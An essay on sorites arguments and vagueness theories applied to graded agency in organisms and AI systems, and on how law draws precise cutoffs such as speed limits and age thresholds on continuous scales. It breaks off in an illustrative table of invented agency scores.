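# Sorites arguments against agency thresholds, and how law draws lines on continua

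## Sorites arguments, graded agency and legal cutoffs

A sorites argument starts from a clear case and moves, by steps too small to matter, to a conclusion that is false or that nobody wants. The name comes from *soros*, Greek for "heap", and the standard example is about heaps of grain. Such arguments arise for any word whose use depends on something that can vary a little at a time, such as height, age or the number of hairs on a head. "Agent" may be one of those words. Many philosophers and AI researchers hold that agency, roughly the capacity to pursue goals and act on them, comes in degrees. If they are right, any point at which a system starts to count as an agent seems to separate two systems that hardly differ. Lawmakers have the same difficulty with age, drivers' blood alcohol and the computing power used to train AI models, but they still write precise numbers into the law.

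### The heap

Eubulides, a Greek philosopher of the fourth century BC, usually gets the credit for the puzzle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) sets it out as a chain of "if" statements, which runs roughly like this:

- A single grain of wheat is not a heap.
- If 1 grain is not a heap, neither are 2.
- If 2 grains are not a heap, neither are 3.
- (And so on, with one premise for every added grain.)
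- If 999,999 grains are not a heap, neither are 1,000,000.
- Therefore 1,000,000 grains are not a heap.

The only logic at work is *modus ponens*, the inference from "if P then Q" and "P" to "Q". The opening premise and the next one together give the result that 2 grains are not a heap. That result and the following premise give the same for 3 grains, and after 999,999 such moves the argument arrives at a million. A shorter version packs the whole chain into one general premise: for every number *n*, if *n* grains are not a heap, then *n* + 1 grains are not a heap. Either way the premises look true and the inference looks safe, yet the conclusion is plainly false. (Philosophers have proposed many diagnoses, from sharp boundaries that nobody can find to new systems of logic.)

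The same reasoning works in the other direction. A million grains make a heap, and removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, so 999,999 grains make a heap, and so on down to one grain. Together, the two arguments imply both that every number of grains makes a heap and that none does.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a sorites argument must meet three conditions. It needs a finite series of cases ordered along a dimension that determines whether the word applies, such as number of grains for "heap", height for "tall" or age for "old". Neighbouring cases must differ only slightly, or not noticeably at all. The word must be true of the case at one end and false of the case at the other. An ordering that meets these conditions is called a *sorites series*. A thousand men lined up by shoe size would not form a sorites series for "bald", even if the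 steps were small and the line ran from a bald man to a hairy one, because shoe size doesn't determine whether someone is bald.

The middle premises are so hard to deny because vague words appear to be *tolerant*, a term from the philosopher Crispin Wright. A word is tolerant if a small enough difference never changes whether it applies. Precise phrases are not tolerant, so nobody is puzzled that "at least 10,000 grains" is true of 10,000 grains and false of 9,999.

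Tolerance also conflicts with simple arithmetic. A man with one hair is bald, and a man with some larger number of hairs is not. There must then be a smallest number of hairs that is enough for a man not to be bald, and a man with one hair fewer must be bald. So it seems there must be a line somewhere in the series, but tolerance does not allow one anywhere.

*Borderline cases* lie between the clear cases. In a borderline case, a word neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply, even for someone who knows all the facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* gives the example of a boy whom people cannot classify as obese or not just by looking at him. If his mother can settle the matter by calculating his body mass index or consulting a chart of weight for height, he was borderline only relative to judging by sight. If no possible method could settle it, he is an absolute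 borderline case, and the difficulty comes from the word "obese". A man 1.8 metres tall is a similar case for "tall", and measuring him more precisely would not settle whether the word applies.

One might hope to tame all this with a third category, putting "borderline" between "yes" and "no". But the edges of that category seem to be blurred as well. Twilight is borderline between day and night, and nobody can say at what moment twilight begins. (Some philosophers, Wright among them, think that this second layer of vagueness is an illusion.)

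### Degrees of agency

Graded agency is the view that systems have agency in degrees, with no jump from none to full agency. Trying to find such a jump among living things is the easiest way to see the view's appeal.

A bacterium compares the concentration of a nutrient from one point to the next and swims along the gradient. Its metabolic state also alters its response, and *Agency as an Inherent Property of Living Organisms* counts this as a primordial form of decision-making. Animals at the paper's next level can choose among several options, so the link between a goal and any one action is looser. Cats acquire new preferences over a lifetime, and scrub jays plan. Humans do all of this and can also question whether their reasons are good. Evolution produced intermediate cases between these examples, since no generation in the line from single-celled ancestors to humans differed much from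 its parents.

*Mind Everywhere* uses intelligence as a measure of what increases along the series. Following the psychologist William James, it defines intelligence as the capacity to reach a goal by different means, and the lower forms need only persistence and some flexibility. How far down the series the word "agent" should apply is a separate question. In *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, Bourrat and Barron (2026) respond cautiously to the recent proposal to treat cells and tissues as agents. They examine what could make something a candidate for having goals, and then consider separately whether explaining it by its goals is useful. Such explanations can be shorter than an account of the mechanism and can suggest hypotheses about how a thing works, but they also carry risks.

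Machines can also be arranged in a series. A thermostat compares a room's temperature with a setting and switches the heating on or off. A chess engine works towards a win despite its opponent's interference, using moves that no programmer listed in advance. A chatbot answers whatever someone types, and with a web browser and the means to run code, it can also carry out tasks. A program further along the series takes an objective from its user and pursues it for days, choosing intermediate steps and replacing those that fail. An engineer can fill in the gaps almost at will by adding one more tool, letting the program run for another hour, or having it ask permission slightly less often.

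Much writing about AI agents assumes a gradation of this kind. According to *AI Agents and Agentic AI* (2025), OpenAI treats "agenticness" as a spectrum, measured by how well a system can adapt and reach complicated goals in changing surroundings with little direct oversight. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), an experimental paper, treats autonomy as continuous and multidimensional. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) describes systems by their autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality, and uses these properties to profile the Go program AlphaGo, a Waymo self-driving car and two language models, one with tools and one without. Its autonomy scale runs from a system that can carry out a single automated task to full autonomy, at which the people in charge have lost control.

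But someone who thinks agency comes in degrees can still accept a threshold. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) proposes minimum requirements for being an agent, then places systems that meet them on a spectrum along five dimensions.

In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, the philosopher Leonard Dung also proposes five dimensions, though not the same ones. A system's levels on all five make up its *agency profile*, which he pictures as a point in a five-dimensional space.

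The most basic dimension is *goal-directedness*. A system has a minimal form of it when it seeks out certain states in many kinds of situation and maintains them when something disturbs them. Dung uses "seeks out" in the philosopher Daniel Dennett's sense, in which a system has a goal when attributing that goal to it helps people predict, understand or control what it does. Chess engines pass this test, but tables and pocket calculators fail it. Saying that a calculator has the goal of getting sums right adds nothing to an account of what it does. A more demanding form requires the system to represent how valuable various outcomes are and which actions lead to them, and to choose the action with the highest expected value. A creature of habit lacks this form because it has learned only which action tends to bring good results in which situation.

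*Autonomy*, in Dung's sense, is the ability to function without someone's intentional intervention. In his example, ChatGPT does nothing until a person enters a prompt, whereas animals and many computer-controlled video game characters act without one. A system is more autonomous when its behaviour depends more on what it has learned than on what its designer built in. *Efficacy* is Dung's term for a system's direct impact on its surroundings, which depends on how much a human has to do for the system to have an effect. A language model that only produces text has none, since a person must read the text and act on it. A system that acts while a person supervises and corrects it has a little, and one that changes the physical world with no help or monitoring has a lot.

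*Planning* is the ability to make decisions that depend on one another over time. Its minimal form is a learned sensitivity to the value of things as means, such as accepting a smaller reward now because it makes a larger one possible later. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system to maximize its total reward over a series of actions, tends to produce this sensitivity. The last and most demanding dimension is *intentionality*, or acting for reasons. A system would qualify if it had beliefs and could reflect on its reasons and endorse or revise them, as humans and perhaps some intelligent animals can.

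Because the dimensions are largely independent, profiles can differ in which dimensions are high as well as in how high they are overall. A person with locked-in syndrome, who can move only their eyes, is high on four dimensions and lacks efficacy. Whether anyone can rank two such different profiles is a separate problem. Égré (2026), in *Vagueness*, points out that when a word has several dimensions, speakers leave unsettled which features count and how to weigh them against each other, as well as where the threshold lies. His example is "intelligent", and "agent" looks like another.

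Dung holds that a system without minimal goal-directedness is not an agent, but he grants that there are probably borderline cases. The thermostat seems a good candidate. It holds a state steady against disturbance, which is half of what Dung requires, but it does so in one kind of situation with one kind of response. An engineer would also learn very little from being told that it "aims" at 20 degrees.

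### The legal vocabulary

A statute that contains a vague word is open to a sorites argument. Silk's *Theories of Vagueness and Theories of Law* gives an example about car tyres, adapted from the legal philosopher Timothy Endicott. A new tyre is not bald. Losing one molecule of rubber never makes a tyre bald. So no tyre ever goes bald, and nobody can break a rule against driving on bald tyres.

The obvious way to block the argument is to put a number in the statute. If the statute requires a tread of some exact depth in millimetres, then at one point in the series a molecule does make the difference, and the argument stops there. Such a number is a *cutoff*, a precise point on a scale at which a legal consequence begins or ends. *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form* (Korobkin 2000) gives the example of a speed limit of 65 miles per hour, under which a driver breaks the law at 66 but not at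 65.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that nobody can make "child" literally mean a person under eighteen just by intending it. Listeners would assume the speaker was changing the word's meaning for some special purpose, and a speaker who admits doing so no longer has to defend the sharp boundary. A statute that defines a child as anyone under eighteen changes the meaning openly. Its drafters need not pretend that childhood ends overnight, though they may still owe people a reason for attaching consequences to that particular birthday.

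The speed limit is also an example of a *rule*, which fixes the test in advance. A *standard* leaves the test to judgment in each case, as in Korobkin's example of a law that requires people to drive "no faster than is reasonable". Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes the two by timing, since lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, and a standard gets its content only afterwards. The choice changes what officials have to do. In an illustration from Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, a police officer who enforces a limit of 55 miles per hour has to find out how fast a car was going, while an officer told to "ensure safe driving" has to decide what safety requires.

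In practice, there is no sharp line between rules and standards. Korobkin argues that a speed limit remains a rule if courts occasionally excuse a driver who was rushing a sick friend to hospital. As unpredictable exceptions multiply, the speed limit becomes more like a standard, and at some stages it is hard to say which it is. Lawyers still use the distinction even though it has borderline cases of its own.

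Many rules rely on a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that lawmakers use in place of the quantity that matters. A minimum driving age of sixteen uses age as a proxy for responsibility, because officials can check age on a birth certificate but no document records responsibility. The fit is never perfect. A rule is *over-inclusive* when it catches cases its purpose does not require, as when the driving age keeps a careful fifteen-year-old off the road. It is *under-inclusive* when it misses cases its purpose does require, as when the same age limit lets a reckless seventeen-year-old drive. Schauer's example of a "No dogs allowed" sign on a restaurant door has both faults, because the rule excludes a well-behaved guide dog but does not exclude bears or pigs.

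Schauer holds that a generalization is a rule only to the extent that people follow it even where it fits badly. If the restaurant's staff turn away exactly the animals that would cause trouble, the sign is at most a rule of thumb. So a lawmaker who adopts a cutoff as a genuine rule accepts in advance that it will produce some wrong results, and close to the line, the cases it gets wrong are nearly identical to cases on the other side.

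Drafters of a legal threshold for agency would have to decide which of a system's capacities to measure, find a proxy for them, and pick a cutoff, knowing that the systems just above and just below it are almost the same. This raises the question of whether anything can justify a line on such a scale.

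## The sorites argument against an agency threshold

Suppose a legislature wants the developer of an AI system to register it, insure it and pay for regular audits once the system is enough of an agent. Someone who thinks that agency comes in degrees can object like this:

1. Agency varies by small steps.
2. A small difference in agency cannot justify a large difference in obligations.
3. Every cutoff separates systems that differ only slightly in agency. So every cutoff is arbitrary.
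4. An arbitrary cutoff cannot justify an obligation. So no agency threshold can justify one.

Premise 3 follows from premise 1, because if the steps are small everywhere, they are small wherever the cutoff falls. Premise 2 then gives the interim conclusion that the cutoff is arbitrary, which at this stage means only that the slight difference in agency there can't support the jump in obligations. Premise 4 makes the arbitrariness matter to a lawmaker.

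The argument depends on what counts as a small step. According to *Vagueness and Legal Theory* (1997), how vague a word is depends on the size of the steps that can make up a sorites series for it. If a person one centimetre shorter than a tall person is always tall, "tall" is vaguer than if this held only for a difference of a tenth of a millimetre. Connecting a chatbot to a web browser is a large step, and one could reasonably hold that it turns a non-agent into an agent. Letting the chatbot work for one more second before it has to ask permission is a tiny step. The objector can choose the step size, and engineers can build systems that differ by that amount.

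Fairness seems to require premise 2. The same article imagines a series of concerts that starts with a clear case of a rave, as defined by a 1994 British statute, with each concert imperceptibly quieter than the last. It finds "no material difference" between the justice of convicting one defendant in the series and that of convicting the next. A court that fined one organizer but not the next would have trouble justifying the difference to the first. An agency threshold would raise the same problem if an AI developer just above it had to pay for audits and one just below it did not.

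### Continuous development

Michael Levin, a biologist who works on embryos and regeneration, has made a biological case for something like premise 1. In *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* (Levin, 2022), he calls it "hopeless to look for a clear bright line" between true cognition and "just physics". By cognition he means any computation between perception and action, including learning, decision-making and problem-solving. He treats pursuing goals as the core of being a self, so his argument covers agency too.

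Levin argues partly from ancestry, since no generation differs much from the one before. Individual development raises the same difficulty, because every human begins as a single cell and no embryo changes abruptly from having no preferences to having some. Finally, Levin considers bioengineering. Researchers have already connected animal brains to robots and taught a dish of neurons to fly a flight simulator. He asks the reader to imagine a human brain that operates an assistive device through a chip (95 per cent human, 5 per cent robot) and, at the other extreme, a robot that carries a few cultured human brain cells. Engineers could build any mixture in between, and no percentage seems to mark the point at which the robot's cognition becomes real.

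In an interview with Thought Economics, Levin calls the continuum "the null hypothesis", meaning that anyone who believes in sharp categories has to argue for them. The psychologists Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008) have done so. They accept that humans and other animals are biologically continuous, but argue that this masks an equally deep discontinuity between their minds. They argue that humans come much closer than any other animal to the systematic, higher-order reasoning about relations that a symbol-manipulating machine can do, and that neither language nor culture alone explains the gap.

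A gap between living species is compatible with small steps between generations, since extinct ancestors may have filled it. It is also an odd place for an agency threshold, because chimpanzees and scrub jays would fall on the same side as calculators. But it shows how the numbered argument could fail. If the AI systems on the market fell into two clusters with nothing in between, no system would be close to a cutoff in the gap, and premise 3 would be false until somebody built a system to fill it.

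Levin grants that systems differ greatly in cognitive function, and he wants experiments to establish how much agency a system has. His test is to find the most efficient way to change the system's behaviour. A mechanical clock's parts have to be altered, while a simple self-regulating device only needs a new set point. Animals respond to rewards and punishments, and humans sometimes respond to arguments. A pigeon can learn to tell videos of dance from videos of martial arts, but producing that result by controlling its neurons one by one would take a lifetime.

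*There's Plenty of Room Right Here*, a paper on biological systems as machines, dismisses questions such as "when does a machine become a robot?" as pseudo-problems, because answering them requires drawing arbitrary lines where there is no discrete transition. That seems right if the question is supposed to have an answer that biologists or engineers could discover. But a legislature that asks which machines need a licence knows that it will have to choose where to draw the line.

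### The word, the cutoff and the two ends

The numbered argument concludes that no cutoff on the scale of agency is defensible. This is different from claiming that the word "agent" has no sharp boundary, and either claim can be true without the other. "Child" has no sharp boundary, but a legislature may still have good reasons for treating people as adults from 18. A law that made developers buy insurance for any AI running on a computer weighing at least 4.137 kilograms would have a sharp cutoff, but the cutoff would be indefensible.

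Neither claim implies that the two ends of the series are alike. *Drawing the Line*, a chapter in a LibreTexts open textbook, uses the term *line-drawing fallacy* for the argument that there is no real difference between Xs and Ys because nobody can draw a definite line between them. Nobody can draw a precise line between day and night, but 2 p.m. is day and 2 a.m. is night. Similarly, hunting rifles and nuclear warheads fall clearly on either side of a line that nobody can draw exactly. Some ways of drawing a line are also wrong, such as counting 1 p.m. as night.

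The argument against agency thresholds doesn't commit this fallacy. Its defender can agree that a pocket calculator is very different from a program that runs a firm's purchasing for a week, and even that only the program's developer should have to pay for audits. But the second concession creates a problem if the duty to pay is all-or-nothing. If the developer at the top of the series has the duty and the developer at the bottom does not, the law must treat two neighbours somewhere in the series differently, just as with hairs on a head. A legislature that refuses to treat any two neighbours differently must require audits of every system or of none.

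The word "agent" leads to the same two extremes. Imagine a series of systems numbered from 0 to 1,000, each a small improvement on the one before. System 0 is a pocket calculator, and system 1,000 is a program that pursues an objective for days and replaces the steps that fail. The calculator is not an agent, so if one small improvement never turns a non-agent into an agent, system 1,000 isn't an agent either. But if we start by accepting that system 1,000 is an agent, and removing a little capacity never changes that, then the calculator is an agent too.

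People do hold views close to both extremes, though usually for other reasons. *On the prospects of basal cognition research becoming fully evolutionary* calls scholars "oligoextensionalists" if they restrict cognition to a few forms of life, such as animals with proper nervous systems, and "panextensionalists" if they attribute it to all forms of life.

In Levin Lab's *Frequently Asked Questions*, Levin grants even a bowling ball a minimal goal, because an engineer who has to get something up a hill can leave it to get down by itself. He rates this as "not 0" on the scale of goal-directedness. That doesn't make the ball an agent, just as having one hair doesn't stop a man from being bald. The same page defines an agent as a system that takes measurements, compares them with a set point and tries to reduce the error. A rolling ball does not meet that definition, though a thermostat seems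 to.

Levin also poses a dilemma for people who think that an organism either has goals or doesn't. If single-celled organisms have goals, then little bags of chemicals have goals. If they don't, then presumably neither did the fertilized egg each human grew from, and anyone who thinks that humans have goals must explain when in development the goals appeared. This is difficult for someone who thinks the goals appeared suddenly, but someone who thinks they emerged gradually can hold that the egg had none without having to say when they first appeared, because there was no first moment.

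At the other extreme, the philosophers Peter Unger and Samuel Wheeler accepted the sceptical half of the sorites and held that words such as "heap", "bald" and "rich" apply to nothing, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. On their view, if "agent" is vague in the same way, it does not apply even to human beings, and a statute that imposed duties on the makers of agents would bind nobody.

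An argument about mammals has the same form and is harder to take seriously. The philosopher David Sanford devised it, and Daniel Dennett uses it in his book *Freedom Evolves*. Pollack, a blogger who writes about Dennett's views on the mind, sets out Dennett's version, which goes roughly as follows:

- Every mammal has a mammal for a mother.
- Only finitely many mammals have ever lived.
- If even one mammal has lived, its mother was a mammal, and so was her mother, and so on without end. That would make infinitely many mammals, so there have never been any.

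The first step is a sorites premise, with generations in place of grains. Denying it seems to commit a biologist to a Prime Mammal, a mammal whose mother was not one. Dennett answers that a long run of hard-to-classify intermediates connected the reptile-like ancestors to the clear mammals, so no abrupt change was needed. Pollack likewise thinks that intentionality, the capacity of thoughts to be about things, entered the world gradually as organisms became more complex. By this reasoning, nobody needs to look for a Prime Agent either. But the mammal argument is only about classification, so answering it leaves the question of obligations open.

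### Four theories of vagueness

Philosophers disagree about what is wrong with the heap argument, and their main theories give different accounts of "agent". For the series above, the argument has 1,000 conditionals of the form "if system *n* is not an agent, neither is system *n* + 1".

*Epistemicists* hold that one of those conditionals is false. They think vague words have sharp boundaries that nobody can find, so some system, say number 413, is an agent even though number 412 is not. Timothy Williamson, who defends this view, thinks the boundary depends on how speakers are disposed to use the word. Nobody could survey all those dispositions, and nobody knows how they determine the boundary.

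Williamson also explains why studying system 413 more closely would not help. A person can know that a system is an agent, and not just guess right, only if very similar systems are agents too. Systems close to the boundary lack this margin for error, so someone who calls system 413 an agent is correct by luck.

Epistemicism is attractive because it keeps ordinary logic, in which every statement is either true or false. But epistemicists must accept that people, by using the word "agent" loosely, have given it an exact boundary that they can never locate. Even defenders of the theory admit that this is hard to accept. Dennett takes the opposite view about the boundaries between species. Philosophy News quotes him as writing that there are "no secret facts" from which a biologist could learn which choice of boundary is right.

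*Supervaluationists* think that the use of "agent" leaves its boundary undecided, and that speakers could draw it in many acceptable places. Suppose the first agent could acceptably be any system from 401 to 600. System 300 is not an agent on any acceptable boundary, so "system 300 is not an agent" is true. System 500 is an agent on some acceptable boundaries but not on others, so "system 500 is an agent" is neither true nor false.

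The sentence "some system in the series is the first agent" is true because it holds wherever the boundary is acceptably drawn. The general premise that a small improvement never produces an agent is false because it fails wherever the boundary is acceptably drawn. But no particular system is the first agent on every acceptable boundary, so none of the 1,000 conditionals is false, although 200 of them fail to be true.

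The cost is a strange result about "some". It is true that some system is the first agent, and there is no system of which it is true that it is the first agent. Supervaluationists answer that only a truth about a particular system would amount to a sharp boundary. They also owe an account of "acceptable", which is vague as well. (Why should the range begin at 401 and not at 398?)

*Degree theorists* say that truth itself comes in degrees, from 0 for wholly false to 1 for wholly true. This seems made for graded agency, and the arithmetic is easy to follow. Let "system *n* is not an agent" be true to degree 1 − *n*/1,000. The sentence is then wholly true of the calculator, half true of system 500 and wholly false of system 1,000. A standard rule from the logician Jan Łukasiewicz gives the degree of truth of a conditional. If Q is at least as true as P, "if P then Q" is wholly true. If Q is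 less true than P, the conditional loses exactly as much truth as there is between them:

degree of "if P then Q" = 1 − (degree of P − degree of Q)

Every step along the series costs 0.001, so each of the 1,000 conditionals is 0.999 true. Each looks fine by itself, and it would take a very fussy person to object to any of them. But the losses add up. After one step the conclusion is 0.999 true, after two steps it is 0.998 true, and after 500 steps it is 0.5 true. After 1,000 steps it is 1 − (1,000 × 0.001) = 0, or wholly false. (Multiplying 0.999 by itself 1,000 times would give about 0.37, but under this rule the losses add.)

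The definition of validity determines whether the flaw is in the argument's premises or its reasoning. If a valid argument only has to lead from wholly true premises to a wholly true conclusion, this one is valid, and the flaw is that its conditionals aren't quite true. Kenton Machina proposed a stricter definition, under which the conclusion must be at least as true as the least true premise. By that definition the argument is invalid, because its least true premise has a truth value of 0.999 and its conclusion 0.

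Degrees of truth differ from degrees of agency. Two men can both be tall without qualification even though one is taller, and two systems could both be agents to degree 1 even though one plans much further ahead. The theory's defenders must also explain why the value for system 500 is 0.5 and not 0.48. The theory creates a new sharp line between the last system for which "not an agent" is wholly true and the first for which it is a little less than wholly true. The numbers above put that line immediately after the calculator, which looks far too early, but any other assignment has to put it somewhere. The theory also assumes that all the cases fall into a single order. Nobody may be able to say which of two reddish patches is redder if they differ in hue and brightness, and systems with different agency profiles could be just as hard to compare.

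*Contextualists* focus on how people's use of a vague word shifts between situations. Suppose someone classifies the 1,001 systems in order and first says "agent" at system 540. The philosopher Diana Raffman suggested in 1994 that the speaker is then inclined to call system 539 and several before it agents too, although she has just said they were not. She therefore never classifies two neighbours differently within a single context. Each conditional seems true because she considers its two systems together, but there is no single context in which all 1,000 are true, so the general premise is false.

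This is rather plausible for "agent". The same chatbot might count as an agent in a conversation about thermostats but not in one about employees.

Critics object that this explains why people find the argument convincing but does not address the argument itself, since the systems form an ordered series whether or not anyone classifies them. Jason Stanley adds a grammatical objection. A speaker can go through the whole series using "heap" only once, by saying "if that is a heap then that is too, and if that is, then that is", and so on. The word's meaning then seems unable to shift partway, at least if it depends on context as "now" does. Raffman replies that "big" shifts in meaning in "That elephant is big, and so is that flea", where the speaker also says the word only once.

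### Advice for a legislator

None of these theories settles where a legislature should put a line. If epistemicists are right, "agent" has a sharp boundary, but a legislature could hit it only by luck and would never know that it had. Supervaluationists can offer a range of acceptable boundaries but no reason to prefer one over another. A degree theorist might propose the system at which "this is an agent" becomes more true than false, but the reason for starting audits at a degree of truth of 0.5 rather than 0.7 would have to come from the purpose of the audits. Contextualists hold that the boundary depends on context, but here the legislature is supplying the context itself.

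A more cautious legislature might try to avoid borderline cases by applying the duty only to systems that are clearly agents. *Vagueness and Legal Theory* considers a similar idea from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who argued that a rule for interpreting vague statutes could remove the uncertainty. The article objects that it is also vague which cases count as doubtful. Someone who listens to the series of ever quieter concerts will begin to have doubts at some particular concert, but she could just as well have begun at a different one.

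Philosophers of law disagree about how much theories of vagueness matter to their field. Timothy Endicott thinks they matter a good deal, partly because epistemicism would imply that a vague law always has a right answer, even in a borderline case. Stephen Schiffer developed his own theory of vagueness and then concluded that such theories have nothing to offer legal philosophy. Silk is also sceptical, and examines the question using a case from Scott Soames.

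In Soames's case, an ordinance bans vehicles from a park and a judge has to decide whether the ban covers skateboards. If the ban was meant to reduce pollution, the judge should let them in, and if it was meant to relieve overcrowding, she should keep them out. Soames argued that epistemicists can't make sense of this flexibility, since they believe a skateboard already either is or isn't a vehicle. Silk replies that the lawmakers' purpose may be among the facts about usage that determine where the hidden boundary lies. If he is right, an epistemicist judge and a contextualist judge can reach the same verdicts by asking what the ban was for.

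### Seamless phenomena

Raffman later developed another theory, on which vagueness consists in the arbitrariness of where speakers stop applying a word. Suppose speakers consider ballerinas in order of age, from 60 down to 20, and say whether each is old. One competent speaker may stop using the word at 33, another at 32 and a third at 31 and a half. None of them is mistaken, so no stopping place has authority over other speakers. A true boundary would, because anyone who went past it would be wrong. But each competent way of using the word stops somewhere, so on each of them the general premise of the sorites is false.

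Her chapter *Vagueness in Law* (2016) applies this way of thinking to courts. When a court seems obliged to draw a sharp boundary between cases that differ only incrementally, Raffman attributes the problem to the relationship between the law and the seamless phenomena it deals with, rather than to the statute's vague wording, which people tend to blame. On her account, vague words help speakers get by in a continuous world without drawing sharp boundaries. Courts can't use them this way because they have to make sharp decisions. A speaker can harmlessly call a 32-year-old ballerina old on Monday and not on Tuesday, but a judge who handled two defendants that way would be treating like cases differently.

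We can test the diagnosis by removing the vague word. Suppose the drafters replace "agent" in their bill with "any system that can work for more than 60 minutes without human input". Very little vagueness remains, except about what counts as input. But the developer whose system works for 61 minutes must still pay for audits while a competitor whose system stops at 60 pays nothing, so the first developer has the same complaint as before.

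Courts sometimes make this substitution themselves, as when they set a fixed period for something that a statute requires "within a reasonable time". *Vagueness and Legal Theory* also gives the example of solitary confinement. Confinement for 24 hours a day is cruel, and so is confinement for one minute less. Repeating that step leads to the conclusion that even a single minute a day is cruel. A prison rule that capped the hours would stop the argument, but it would not help a prisoner released one minute before the cap, who has suffered practically the same treatment as one held a minute past it.

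### If someone solved the heap

Suppose epistemicists are right and an oracle announces the hidden boundary: system 413 is the first agent. The heap-style argument about "agent" would be over, since everyone could see which conditional was false. But if system 413 differs from system 412 only in running for one more second before it asks permission, knowing the boundary does not make it any fairer to charge one developer for audits and exempt the other. Premise 2, that a small difference in agency cannot justify a large difference in obligations, is as plausible as before.

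Theorists of vagueness answer the heap argument by looking for a false step, or for a small loss of truth at each step that adds up over the series. The numbered argument survives these responses because it applies premise 2 only once, at whatever cutoff the legislature proposes.

Premise 2 is also weaker than tolerance. If "agent" is tolerant, no two neighbours can differ in whether the word applies. Premise 2 rules out only a *large* difference in obligations, so a legislature could satisfy it by letting obligations grow gradually with agency. A defender of a sharp cutoff has to argue against the premise itself, perhaps by saying that the difference between two neighbours was never meant to be the only justification for their different obligations.

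Premise 4, that an arbitrary cutoff cannot justify an obligation, is even further from the philosophy of language, since it concerns what lawmakers owe to the people they bind. Opinions about it seem to vary with the stakes. Pollack is not much troubled by an arbitrary voting age. Some 17-year-olds have better political judgment than their elders, but he thinks a qualification test would be a bad idea, and the excluded teenagers will soon be old enough to vote. He finds arbitrary lines much harder to accept for embryos and animals, where more depends morally on which side a being falls. If he is right, premise 4 is too sweeping as it stands. Whether it holds for a duty on AI developers then depends on whether reasons that favour a range of the scale, but no single point in it, can support a line well enough.

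## Whether systems can be ranked by how much agency they have

The imagined series of 1,001 systems, from the pocket calculator to the program that works for days, depends on each system having a little more agency than the one before. We can check that kind of claim about height with a tape measure. Agency is harder to compare because a system can gain in one capacity while losing in another, and Dung declines to assume that it always makes sense to ask which of two systems has "more" of it. A sorites argument needs an ordered series, and a legal threshold seems to need a scale, so both may fail if nobody can rank AI systems by agency.

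### Crowds, jobs and novelists

In *The Use of Vague Language in Law and Adjudication*, Endicott (1997) uses the word "crowd" to show how an ordering can fail. A thousand people scattered across Hyde Park might be a borderline crowd because they are so spread out, and six angry people shouting in a tight group outside a government building might be one because they are so few.

If the six shouters and the thousand were equally crowd-like, adding a seventh shouter would make the shouters more of a crowd than the thousand, because a knot of seven people is more of a crowd than a knot of six. But it seems absurd that one newcomer could make that difference. A millimetre does break the tie between two men of exactly the same height, so the two groups are not tied in that way. Endicott concludes that the relation "more truly a crowd" is incomplete, meaning that for some pairs of groups, neither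 is more of a crowd than the other and they are not equal either.

Whether a group is a crowd depends on its number and density, and the meaning of "crowd" doesn't determine how much of one makes up for less of the other. Number and density at least have units, but whether a man is bald depends partly on how his hair is arranged, which has none. A good novelist has humour and imagination, which readers can assess but not measure. Endicott calls criteria like these *immensurate*. If researchers asked people to score their acquaintances for niceness, people would no doubt write down numbers, but the numbers would be more precise than what they know about niceness.

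Many comparisons are still easy. Endicott borrows an example from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, in which someone must choose between a teaching job with better hours and a job in law with better pay. There may be no answer to which is better overall. But a job that is better than another in every respect is better overall, and plenty of jobs are clearly worse than both of these.

The philosopher James Griffin thought that options nobody can rank are roughly equal, so a chooser may treat them as ties. Endicott replies with the example of a large pay rise for teachers. The rise makes teaching much more attractive, but someone choosing between teaching and another career could still reasonably see no reason to think either one better. If so, the two careers were not roughly equal before the rise, and unrankable pairs are not limited to near-ties.

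"Agent", like "crowd", seems to depend on several factors that can't always be weighed precisely against each other. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* rates a system's efficacy by combining how much it can change with the kind of environment it works in. A system with limited powers in a physical environment gets level 3, and so does one with intermediate powers that can affect the world only through people. If the physical system gained slightly finer control of its gripper, it would not obviously have more efficacy than the other system, which suggests that the two were not exactly equal before. The paper doesn't claim that they were, since its levels are broad bands, and it warns that the weighting of the environments may need adjusting for particular uses. This difficulty arises within efficacy alone, which is one of the paper's four dimensions.

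Individual measurements can also hide a choice of weights. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) surveys the tests available for five dimensions of "agenticness". One dimension, interaction with the environment, covers navigation, tool use, spatial reasoning and robustness. One index of tool use in the survey gives a system 1 point for the best use of a tool, subtracts 1 for misuse and half a point for overlooking a better tool, and then divides the total by the number of opportunities. These weights reflect a judgment that overlooking a better tool is half as bad as misusing one.

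### Sixty per cent of the treatment

Katz and Sandroni (2021), in *Disorder and Discontinuity in Law and Morality*, use Endicott's point to explain why courts give all-or-nothing verdicts. They are answering Adam Kolber, a legal scholar who wants legal consequences to change more gradually with the facts. Their argument goes like this:

1. Every legal concept has clear cases and clear non-cases, and the cases that reach court tend to lie in between.
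2. It is tempting to give these an in-between treatment. If a killing is 60 per cent of the way to self-defence, the killer should get 60 per cent of the treatment due to someone who acted in self-defence.
3. This requires an ordering of the in-between cases, at least a rough one.
4. Several plausible principles order them differently, and nothing decides between the principles.
5. So courts put each case in one of two bins.

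Katz and Sandroni's argument depends mostly on step 4, which they introduce with the example of a hiring committee. The committee has six vacancies and a hundred candidates. Its members agree on rejecting ninety and hiring three, but they disagree about the other seven. Six is only a target, so they can hire a few more or fewer. Katz and Sandroni expect them to be drawn to hiring either the three candidates everyone supports or the ten who aren't unanimously rejected. To hire exactly six, the committee would have to rank the disputed seven, and different voting methods would produce different rankings.

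Voting theory's best-known puzzle explains the difficulty. In the version below, the candidates are AI systems and the voters are dimensions of agency. The scores, out of 10, are invented.

| | Autonomy | Planning | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| System X | 9 | 2 | 5 |
| System Y | 5 | 9 | 2 |
| System Z | 2 | 5 | 9 |

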